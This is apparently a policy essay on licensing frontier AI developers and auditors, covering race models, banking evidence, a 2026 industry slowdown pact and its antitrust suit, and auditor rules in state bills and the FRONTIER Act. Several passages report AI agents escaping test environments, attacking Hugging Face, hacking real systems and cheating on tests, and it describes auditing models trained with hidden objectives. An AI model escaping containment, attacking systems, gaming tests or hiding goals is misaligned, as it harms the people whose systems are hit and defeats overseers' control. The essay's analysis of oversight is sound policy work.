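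Some opponents go further and argue that competition itself makes AI safer. Zhang (2024) argues in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* that people can compare a chatbot's answers with those of other chatbots and news sources, so licensing is unnecessary for problems such as misinformation and bias. This is plausible for errors that users can notice and correct. Competition does not help a hospital attacked with an AI model, because the hospital did not choose the model and rival models cannot undo the attack. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system.

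The hardest objection for supporters to answer is that nobody can see which companies a licence has kept from starting. Those companies cannot lobby against the rules as established developers can. A regulator could reveal part of this loss by publishing how long each applicant waited, how much it spent on compliance and how many applicants gave up, but these figures would leave out founders who read the requirements and decided not to apply.

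## Are fewer AI developers safer?

A licence that entrenched the leading developers might still be worth having if it made a catastrophe less likely. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not choosing between AI companies, so they may care more about safety than about prices. Some researchers argue that having fewer developers would in itself be safer, because each would feel less pressure to rush.

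### A race between speed and safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, falls by chance somewhere between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

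c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are n teams, none of which knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds risk, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

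s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

More teams make the race more dangerous because a team's carelessness matters to it only if it wins. With eight teams instead of two, each is less likely to win and so has less reason to be careful, but cutting corners still gives it as large an advantage as before.

The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to teams with the greatest enmity (e = 1). By dropping all its precautions, a team can close a capability gap of up to half the full range when μ is 2, but only a tenth when μ is 10. Nobody has measured μ or e for real AI companies, so the percentages are not forecasts.

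| Whose capability each team knows | μ | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams | Risk with 8 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 2 | 0% | 60% | 75% |
| Only its own | 2 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 2 | 42% | 67% | 78% |
| Nobody's | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 10 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Everyone's | 10 | 10% | 22% | 32% |

Fewer teams usually means less risk, but two teams are more dangerous than five if μ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

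In the model, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. If they know everything, a leader with a close rival skimps on safety to stay ahead. A law that made developers publish how capable their unreleased models were could therefore make the race more dangerous. This concern doesn't extend to publishing safety practices, because the model covers only knowledge of capability.

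### Which developers would a licence remove?

When every team knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the team in second place. The risk in the table falls with fewer teams because chance tends to leave larger gaps between them. But an expensive licence is most likely to exclude the weakest teams rather than a random selection. If it excluded the third to eighth teams, the leader would be exactly as careless as before.

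Reducing enmity between teams can lower the risk as much as reducing the number of teams. The formula for teams that know nobody's capability multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so halving either has the same effect. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and starting joint projects. They think the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge.

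The result also depends on several simplifications:

- **There is one race and one winner.** In reality, a company that is a few months behind can still earn billions, so it has less reason to gamble on coming first.
- **Only the winner can cause a disaster.** If the losers' models are dangerous too, extra developers add more risk than the model suggests.
- **Every team knows how risky its choices are.** If some teams underestimate the danger, a larger field is more likely to include a very overconfident one, which will take few precautions and may win for that reason.
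- **Nobody enforces a minimum level of safety.** If a regulator could hold every team to a safety level of at least 0.8, the risk could not exceed 20 per cent, however many teams took part.

The last of these matters most for licensing. A standard that developers can't evade limits the risk directly, whether or not it drives any of them out of the market. The number of developers matters more if the regulator can't tell how careful they are.

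### What banks did when competition increased

Banking offers the best real-world test, because governments have long restricted entry to it, partly to discourage excessive risk. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) studied American deposit insurance, for which the government charged banks a fixed rate regardless of their risk. Insured depositors had little reason to leave a reckless bank, and its owners could keep the profits from a gamble while the insurer covered much of any loss.

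This system worked well for most of its first 50 years, then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Keeley attributed the change to growing competition, which had reduced the value of a bank's charter (its licence to operate). With less to lose, banks made riskier investments and held less capital (the owners' own money, which absorbs losses first). He found that charter values had fallen in the 1960s and 1970s as measures of bank risk rose.

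A weak economy could have produced the same pattern by reducing banks' profits and making their loans riskier. Later studies of charter values and risk had mixed results. Part of a charter's value also comes from things other than restricted entry, such as the bank's expertise and deposit insurance.

The effect of competition is hard to isolate because a thriving town may both attract new banks and borrow more, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Ideally, researchers would randomly assign entry rules to otherwise identical towns.

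Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) found something close to such an experiment in nineteenth-century banking law. A new national bank needed at least $50,000 in capital in a town of up to 6,000 people, but $100,000 in a slightly larger one. A town of 5,900 people is much like a town of 6,100, but opening a bank was considerably easier in the smaller town.

In a 2020 presentation of their research, Carlson and colleagues noted that, in theory, competition between banks might increase lending, as it increases output in most markets, or reduce it, because a bank that expects to lose a young business to a rival may not take the trouble to get to know it.

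Banks in the towns that were easier for banks to enter lent more, and economic activity there increased. But these banks also took more risks and were more likely to default. The tougher entry rule therefore made banks safer but held back the local economy.

This is stronger evidence than Keeley's that competition causes risk-taking. It also shows that deposit insurance is not the only reason it does, because federal deposit insurance did not begin until the 1930s. However, a higher capital requirement can make a new bank safer directly, as well as protecting existing banks from competition. Carlson and colleagues found both greater safety and lost growth, but they did not show that the safety was worth the lost growth.

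### Would protected AI developers be as careful?

Rent gives a company a reason to behave well only if misconduct can make the company lose it. *Closure Rules, Market Power* explains that in the theories of Keeley and others, a bank's charter has value to shareholders only if the bank stays solvent. A bank that gambles badly enough becomes insolvent, which an examiner can verify. An AI developer, however, can take a terrible risk and remain very profitable. OpenAI remained solvent when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it would have lost a licence only if a regulator had decided that its conduct justified revoking it.

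The company must also bear enough of the loss itself, and scarcity can't make it careful about losses far larger than its own value. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, all of which it would lose with its licence. Releasing a model early would earn it $20 billion but carry a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing outsiders $10 trillion. The expected harm to outsiders is $100 billion, so it should wait. But even if it is certain to lose its licence after a disaster, its own expected loss is only $5 billion, so it releases the model. The licence would have to be worth more than $2 trillion for the company to wait.

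Finally, the government must be willing to close the company. Bank regulators have sometimes let failing institutions stay open, and governments would be just as tempted to spare an AI developer that hospitals and the armed forces relied on. Suppose that cutting the number of developers from eight to two raised the value of each licence from $500 billion to $1 trillion, but reduced the chance of closure after a disaster from 80 to 30 per cent. The expected penalty for a disaster would fall from $400 billion to $300 billion.

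The lesson from banking therefore applies best to misconduct that a regulator can detect early, at companies customers could replace, and least to the rare disaster that most worries supporters of licensing.

### How having few developers can be dangerous

If everyone depends on the same few models, a single flaw can affect everyone at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI, and every model has a 2 per cent chance each year of a fault that makes it unusable. If all the hospitals use one model, there is a 2 per cent chance that all 1,000 lose it. If ten models with unrelated faults serve 100 hospitals each, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one fails, but less than one in a million that half or more fail in the same year. Both arrangements disrupt an average of 20 hospitals a year, but the second is safer because patients can go to hospitals that are still running normally.

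Having more developers provides less protection if their models share the same faults. Ten companies that train their agents in the same way may all produce agents that cheat on tests, and agents from OpenAI and at least one other developer have hacked real systems during tests. But having a variety of models available did help Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to respond to the July attack.

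With fewer developers, fewer people may also be free to look for faults. If each outside research group has a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one group finds it is 88 per cent with 20 groups working separately, but only 41 per cent with five. Licensing developers could limit this research without forbidding it, by reducing the number of models that outsiders can examine, especially if it stopped companies from publishing weights. Researchers may also hesitate to criticise one of only two or three companies that could employ them or give them access.

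Competition for staff can even encourage safety. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an interest in telling this story, but it is plausible. This pressure works only if engineers have several employers to choose from. He also admits that a leading company can have more influence on its rivals, but speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

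Leaving AI development to a few companies would also give them power over everyone else. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition could make the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a large stake in the rules even if its fears were sincere. A licence that left only two or three companies would make officials more dependent on them for advice, tax revenue and AI itself.

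Having fewer developers does not necessarily stop them from racing. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Only a handful of companies were at the frontier then. However, a few companies can agree to slow down together more easily than many can.

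### Can rivals agree to slow down?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) called on frontier developers to limit how fast their models improve, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could get out of control. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety work before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

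Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers took nine hours to endorse a slower pace. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agreed publicly the same day. Hundreds of companies could hardly have agreed that quickly.

The race model shows why developers might want an agreement. With μ at 2 and e at 1, five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, each choose a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If one team switches to complete safety and the others don't, its chance of winning drops from 20 to about 3 per cent, and the risk falls only to 58 per cent. If all five switch, each still has a 20 per cent chance of winning, and the risk falls to zero.

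But each would then be tempted to cheat. A team that secretly lowered its safety to 0.7 would raise its chance of winning to 35 per cent and bring back a disaster risk of about 10 per cent. An agreement therefore needs someone to check that companies keep to it. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks do for government supervisors. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

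Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They accused the companies of breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If a company improves its product more slowly because its rivals have promised to do the same, its customers get less for their money. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

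The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, describing the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, which the plaintiffs treat as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, and its policy chief then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Nobody had publicly named a maximum speed, and the companies can respond that endorsing an idea on social media is not a binding promise to limit a product.

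The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding privately among themselves to slow down. They do not allege that the safety fears are fake, and they accept that a company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Companies do sometimes stop alone, as when Fortune reported, eight days after the suit, that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. But in the race model, one careful team makes little difference.

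Concern for safety may not be much of a defence for restricting competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. It left exceptions to antitrust law on such grounds to Congress.

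Some in Congress were willing to consider an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to add one in September. The Trump administration was hostile to the idea. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more regulation and permission to agree on limits. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

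How suspicious one should be of an exemption depends on what it would cover. Amodei described a narrow waiver, but Law360 described a request for a broad exemption. If companies only tell one another how their agents escaped, customers lose little and everyone learns from the mistake. If they agree on how quickly to improve their models, they may save money on research while charging the same prices. But such an agreement would also slow the race, so a waiver narrow enough to reassure competition officials might not achieve its main purpose.

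An agreement to slow down is in one respect less likely than an ordinary cartel to enrich its members. If four companies hold back their models, developers outside the agreement can catch up and take their customers. That protects consumers, but it also means the most capable models may soon come from companies that never agreed to slow down. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, pointed out that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

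A law that applied to every frontier developer would avoid this problem and largely answer the plaintiffs' objection, because the government would set the pace. Amodei proposed such a law in November. The White House had chosen a different approach on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

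## Who would be allowed to audit AI companies?

The accord that six AI companies signed in September relies partly on audits, and so do most of the recent bills, so somebody must decide who may carry them out. The developer can choose any auditor, or the state can keep a list of auditors, endorse the good ones, or forbid companies to use any it has not approved. In 2026 American legislators put forward laws or bills of all four kinds.

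### What must an auditor prove, and to whom?

Who would be allowed to audit an AI company depends partly on what the auditor is checking. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety plan. If the plan requires two people to approve every transfer of model weights, the auditor can search the records for transfers that only one person approved. In an adequacy audit, the auditor assesses whether the plan is good enough to prevent a catastrophe, which takes much more judgement and some knowledge of what the models can do.

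Illinois requires the least proof of an auditor's competence. Its SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits from 2028 by auditors with "demonstrated competence". Auditors need no licence, so they don't have to prove this to an official before they start. The developer first judges whether an auditor is competent, and the state would probably question that judgement only after something had gone wrong. The law also has rules on what auditors may see and what developers must publish, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

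California has combined a compulsory register of AI auditors with a voluntary endorsement. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the registration law was filed on 9 September. Nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering, which seems to cover a consultant who checks recruitment software for bias as well as an organisation that tests frontier models. CIO Dive reports that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. These standards govern conduct, so an auditor could meet them without being competent.

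The voluntary part is SB 813, which the governor approved on the same day (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). From 1 January 2027 the state can designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) that have suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. In Congress "IVO" means a licensed auditor, but in California it is closer to the title of certified public accountant in Friedman's day. Companies can choose an auditor with the designation or hire a registered auditor without it.

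New York may go further and, in effect, require verifiers to be licensed. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would let large developers choose their own verifier until the end of 2028, provided that neither has a financial stake in the other. From 2029 they could use only verifiers accredited by the state's AI office. Applicants would have to show expertise in corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models, and an ability to deal with conflicts of interest. The office would have until 1 July 2028 to write the rules, which could leave it six months to accredit enough verifiers for every large developer.

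The New York bill would require verifiers to check only whether a developer complied with its own plan. They could point out where the plan was too vague to check, but they would not have to judge whether it was safe. In late July, FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) showed no action on the bill beyond its referral to a committee in May.

The European Union has the most formal procedure for approving auditors, though it does not cover frontier models. Under the EU's AI Act, a "notified body" must assess certain high-risk systems, such as AI in some medical devices, before their makers can sell them. To become a notified body, an applicant must satisfy a national authority that it is competent, independent and able to keep information confidential, and it normally needs liability insurance. The European Commission and other member states then have two weeks to object if the applicant holds an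 accreditation certificate, or two months if it relies on other documents. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models instead.

| Law or bill | What the auditor must show | Who decides | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Demonstrated competence and independence | The developer, at first | Signed 6 July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Registration and proper conduct | State registry | Became law 9 September 2026 |
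| California SB 813 | Expertise, credible methods and independence | State agency, if the auditor wants its endorsement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| New York S10373 | Technical and compliance expertise; control of conflicts of interest | State AI office, from 2029 | In committee in late July 2026 |
| Massachusetts bill | Independence from the developer | The developer, which hires the evaluator | Passed the state senate |
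| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Demonstrated competence and no financial ties | The developer, at first | In a House committee in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Independence from the AI industry and an adequate plan | Under Secretary of Commerce | In a House committee in September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Competence, independence, confidentiality and usually insurance | National authority, subject to objections | Rules in force since August 2025 |

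Virginia has not decided what to require of IVOs. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state might license them, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license auditors

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of audit, one of which is an annual compliance audit of every large developer. Like Illinois, the bill requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence". The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. No official would approve the auditor beforehand.

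Only very large developers would also need a licensed auditor, called an IVO, to judge whether their precautions are adequate. To count as very large, a developer must exceed both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. A company that had spent $20 billion on AI over three years but taken in only $4 billion would not need a licensed auditor, even if its models were very dangerous.

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to write the licensing rules. It also sets out what the rules must contain.

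An applicant would first submit a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it intends to use, how it would prescribe remedies and check that the developer had carried them out, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The plan would also list any subcontractors and the technical qualifications of the people doing the work. The bill therefore does not create a standard test for developers. One applicant might propose to release a test agent inside a copy of the developer's systems and see whether it could reach the internet, while another might focus on how staff respond to alerts.

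The Under Secretary would then have to make two findings. One is that the applicant has shown its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry", which is broader than independence from the company it will assess. A consulting firm that installs AI software in hospitals might not qualify even if it had never worked for OpenAI. But every IVO would presumably get part of its income from AI developers' fees, so the rules would have to specify which ties are acceptable.

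The Under Secretary would also have to find that every element of the plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. No auditor could meet this condition if it were read literally, because an auditor can recommend a remedy but can't make the developer adopt it. The Under Secretary would have to read it more loosely or license nobody. The bill gives little guidance on how loosely to read it, though that choice would largely determine how many auditors there are.

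Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, would advise on granting and revoking licences. Officials may well need their advice, but the bill does not specify who can sit on the panels. Unless the rules exclude them, existing IVOs could advise on whether to license a competitor, as members of licensed trades have often done on American licensing boards.

An IVO would have to report at least every six months, and its work would cover models that the developer uses only internally. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a bad one. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it was responding, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that response was enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72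 hours.

Finally, the rules must list findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence, including that:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- a change has compromised its independence from the industry;
- models it verified have not achieved acceptable levels of risk mitigation;
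- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has failed in its other duties under the Act.

If a model that an IVO verified turns out to be unsafe, the IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. This rewards auditors for reporting problems, but also for listing every conceivable fault, since an auditor that recommends 100 changes is more likely to have mentioned the one that mattered. The developer might then miss the serious warning among the trivial ones.

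Regulators rarely revoke a licence because the holder's methods are obsolete. A certified accountant does not normally lose the right to practise because someone has invented a better way to find fraud. The rule makes sense in a field where a test can go out of date within a year, but it makes investing in an audit business riskier.

### What would an IVO have to lose?

The bill has to rely mainly on the threat of revocation to deter misconduct by IVOs, because it removes other penalties. It forbids IVOs to knowingly misrepresent anything important, but the fines in that part of the bill apply only to developers.

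IVOs would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The one exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO deliberately hid a flaw in a model, and the model later destroyed a hospital group's computer systems without injuring anyone, the group could not sue the IVO for its losses.

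There is a reasonable argument for giving auditors some protection from liability, because careful firms might not apply without it. If an auditor earned $10 million from an assessment and had a 1 per cent chance of being liable for $1 billion in damage, its expected loss would equal its fee. But Congress could have limited damages, or required insurance as the EU does, without protecting auditors that lie about property risks.

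### Could the system start with a single auditor?

The FRONTIER Act is evidently meant to create a competitive market. The 74-page bill does not cap the number of licences, and it requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out.

The audit market could still begin as a monopoly. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first licence going to an auditor "with capacity to accept an engagement". That one-year period would begin even if the only licensed auditor had room for just one client.

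If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the first IVO got its licence a year later, the duty would begin by 1 January 2029. If the bill covered five developers and the only IVO could audit only two, the other three would be breaking the law, and each could owe up to $1 million a day. The bill makes no exception for a developer that can't find an auditor. The attorney general might choose not to sue, but a developer that took the threat seriously would pay the IVO almost any fee below $365 million a year.

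More auditors would probably apply during the year's wait, especially if they expected high fees. But the bill sets no deadline for deciding applications, and there could be little work to share. If five developers each paid $10 million a year and a competent IVO cost $20 million a year to run, the fees would support only two IVOs. IVOs might cover part of their costs by doing compliance audits, which require no licence, for smaller developers.

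Subcontracting would also help. A licensed IVO could pay a specialist laboratory to test a model's knowledge of biology, for example. The laboratory would not need its own licence, but it would have to follow the same rules on qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and the IVO would remain responsible for the result. Small organisations with one valuable skill could take part, but only if an IVO hired them.

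If the licensing standard were so strict that no auditor could meet it, the duty would never begin, and the largest developers would face only a compliance audit, like their smaller competitors. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny might therefore welcome very demanding rules for auditors.

### Which state laws would survive?

The FRONTIER Act's ban on new state audit duties is aimed at laws including Illinois's SB 315, according to Rep. Trahan's office. New York's bill would be vulnerable too, because it limits which auditors developers may hire. California's register may be safer because it regulates auditors, and the federal bill restricts only duties that states place on developers. If the register survives, an auditor might need both a federal licence and a California registration for the same job.

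None of this will take effect unless the bill passes. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam had been pressing for the committee to take up the bill that month and to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack.

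The bill's auditors might also arrive too late. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) called the bill a meaningful step but wanted records made as events happen and verification that is truly independent. The alert that OpenAI's staff received on 27 June shows why such records matter. If nobody wrote down why the test should continue, an auditor who came in December would have to rely on the memories of people who, after a scandal, had reason to remember selectively. The bill requires developers to keep audit reports, and the largest to keep the material behind IVOs' assessments, but it has no general rule about recording such decisions as staff make them.

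### The idea of a market for regulators

The idea that private auditors should devise their own methods and hold a government licence owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they proposed that governments decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators but could choose which. Hadfield and Clark published an earlier version in 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI.

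For example, a government could limit driverless cars to one serious injury per ten million miles. One private regulator might require better sensors and another might require human drivers to supervise the cars remotely, and each car company would choose between the regulators. If the cars under one regulator exceeded the limit, that regulator would lose its licence. Officials would need to count injuries to enforce the limit, without having to know which sensor was best.

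Hadfield and Clark hoped that competition would encourage regulators to invent better and cheaper methods, and that private firms could attract experts whom governments struggle to hire. Competition could also make regulators more lenient, so the government has to check their results.

Results are much harder to check when the aim is to prevent a rare catastrophe. If each developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing one in any year, a private regulator with three clients would have a 74 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years. A regulator whose clients were ten times safer would have a 97 per cent chance. Both records would most likely be clean, and they could differ only after a catastrophe had happened.

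The FRONTIER Act keeps the original idea of letting applicants propose their own auditing methods, but it requires officials to judge those methods in advance. It also gives auditors less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would have, because an IVO can recommend changes or report a developer but cannot impose its own rules.

A different version would reward developers for taking part. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposed in 2025 that private bodies certify developers who volunteer, and that certified developers receive protection from some lawsuits over misuse by customers. An early version of California's SB 813 offered certified developers a similar advantage in court. Such protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but victims would lose some legal rights before anybody knew whether certified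 models were safer. McNerney's summary of the enacted law mentions no such protection.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Fathom and McNerney's office described the bill as the country's first state framework of its kind. Participation is voluntary, so California could test whether companies want an endorsed auditor before anyone requires one.

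A more basic objection is that a licensing office would struggle to tell which applicants have good methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment as a way to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more expertise, but it describes effective assessment as an open challenge, because tests often fail to measure what their designers intend and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

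### Who could do the work now?

The existing suppliers of audits are small research groups, government institutes and commercial firms. METR, a nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack and tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive their developers. The American and British governments each have an institute that tests frontier models. Accounting and compliance firms know how to inspect records and interview employees, but most have less experience finding dangerous abilities in models.

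The people with the most relevant knowledge have often worked for the companies they would be checking. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, used to work at OpenAI, for example. Excluding everyone with such a background would rule out many of the best candidates. California and New York have considered narrower restrictions. An earlier version of California's AB 1405, summarised in LegiList's *AB 1405*, had a rule about auditors whom the company had employed in the previous 12 months. New York's bill would let officials stop a verifier's staff from taking a job with a developer for a period after leaving the verifier.

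A licence could account for auditors' different abilities by using the four assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues. At the lowest level, an auditor examines a system for a limited time. Verification at the highest level is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next one up as a near-term goal for those with the most advanced models.

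A regulator could license each auditor for audits up to a certain level of difficulty. New organisations could then start with simpler audits and apply for a higher licence later. If there were only one licence, requirements strict enough for the hardest audits would be too strict for newcomers.

They also propose a body to oversee the auditors. Unlike an entrance test, it could check finished audits. If it repeated part of one audit in ten and found that an auditor had missed obvious faults, it would have much better evidence of incompetence than the auditor's original application could provide.

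### What do existing credentials test?

Several professional bodies already offer credentials in AI governance or auditing, for individuals and for organisations. None of them is a licence.

ISACA, an association for people who audit computer systems, offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognised qualification, such as ISACA's certification for information systems auditors, and pass a multiple-choice exam on AI governance, AI operations and audit techniques. The IAPP, which began as an association of privacy professionals, offers a credential for AI governance professionals. Its multiple-choice exam covers how AI works, the relevant laws, and how organisations should manage AI's development and use. IAPP candidates don't need previous experience.

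These exams can show that someone understands the vocabulary, knows the main rules and can plan an orderly audit, which is useful for compliance audits. They do not show that the person can bring out a model's hidden abilities or notice that a supposedly isolated test computer can reach the internet.

For organisations, the closest credential is based on two international standards. ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to manage its risks. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including their impartiality and their auditors' competence. An accreditation body can use the 2025 standard to check the certifier, which checks the AI company.

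Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, a compliance firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Such a certificate is evidence that a company has an organised way of handling risks, but it does not certify that any particular model is safe. An auditor like Schellman could have checked whether OpenAI had a procedure for responding to alerts and whether staff followed it on 27 June. It would have needed different expertise to judge whether the procedure was adequate for agents that were good at hacking.

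A licence that required every auditor to hold an ISACA or IAPP credential could have the same weakness as the accountants' fifth year of study. It could exclude some of the researchers who are best at finding faults in models, while admitting people who had never tested one. It would also give the associations that sell the exams a reason to lobby for the rule. It would be more sensible to accept such a credential as proof of one skill, for the team member who reviews records and procedures.

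A practical exam would be a better test of technical ability. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran a similar test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams identified the objective. A licensing office could give applicants the same kind of problem and replace the model regularly so that nobody could learn the answer in advance.

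Four teams are too few to set a pass mark, and an auditor that can find a planted fault may still miss one that arose naturally. The team that failed could only ask the model questions, while the other three could also examine its weights and training data. The same auditors might therefore pass or fail depending on their access, and licensing them would not improve that access unless the law also required developers to open their systems.

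## Does competition among auditors make audits better or worse?

Competition among auditors benefits the public if they compete by doing the same checks faster or more cheaply, but harms it if they compete by being lenient. An auditor skilled enough to find a dangerous flaw in an AI model may still play it down in the report, because the developer pays for the report and may prefer a favourable one.

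When developers can shop for auditors, having more auditors makes it easier to get a dangerous model approved. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, but each auditor independently has a 20 per cent chance of judging it acceptable. A developer that can sound out every auditor before hiring one has a 36 per cent chance of finding one that would approve the model if there are two auditors, and an 89 per cent chance if there are ten. If somebody else picks the auditor at random, the chance of approval is 20 per cent however many auditors there are.

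### Car inspections in New York State

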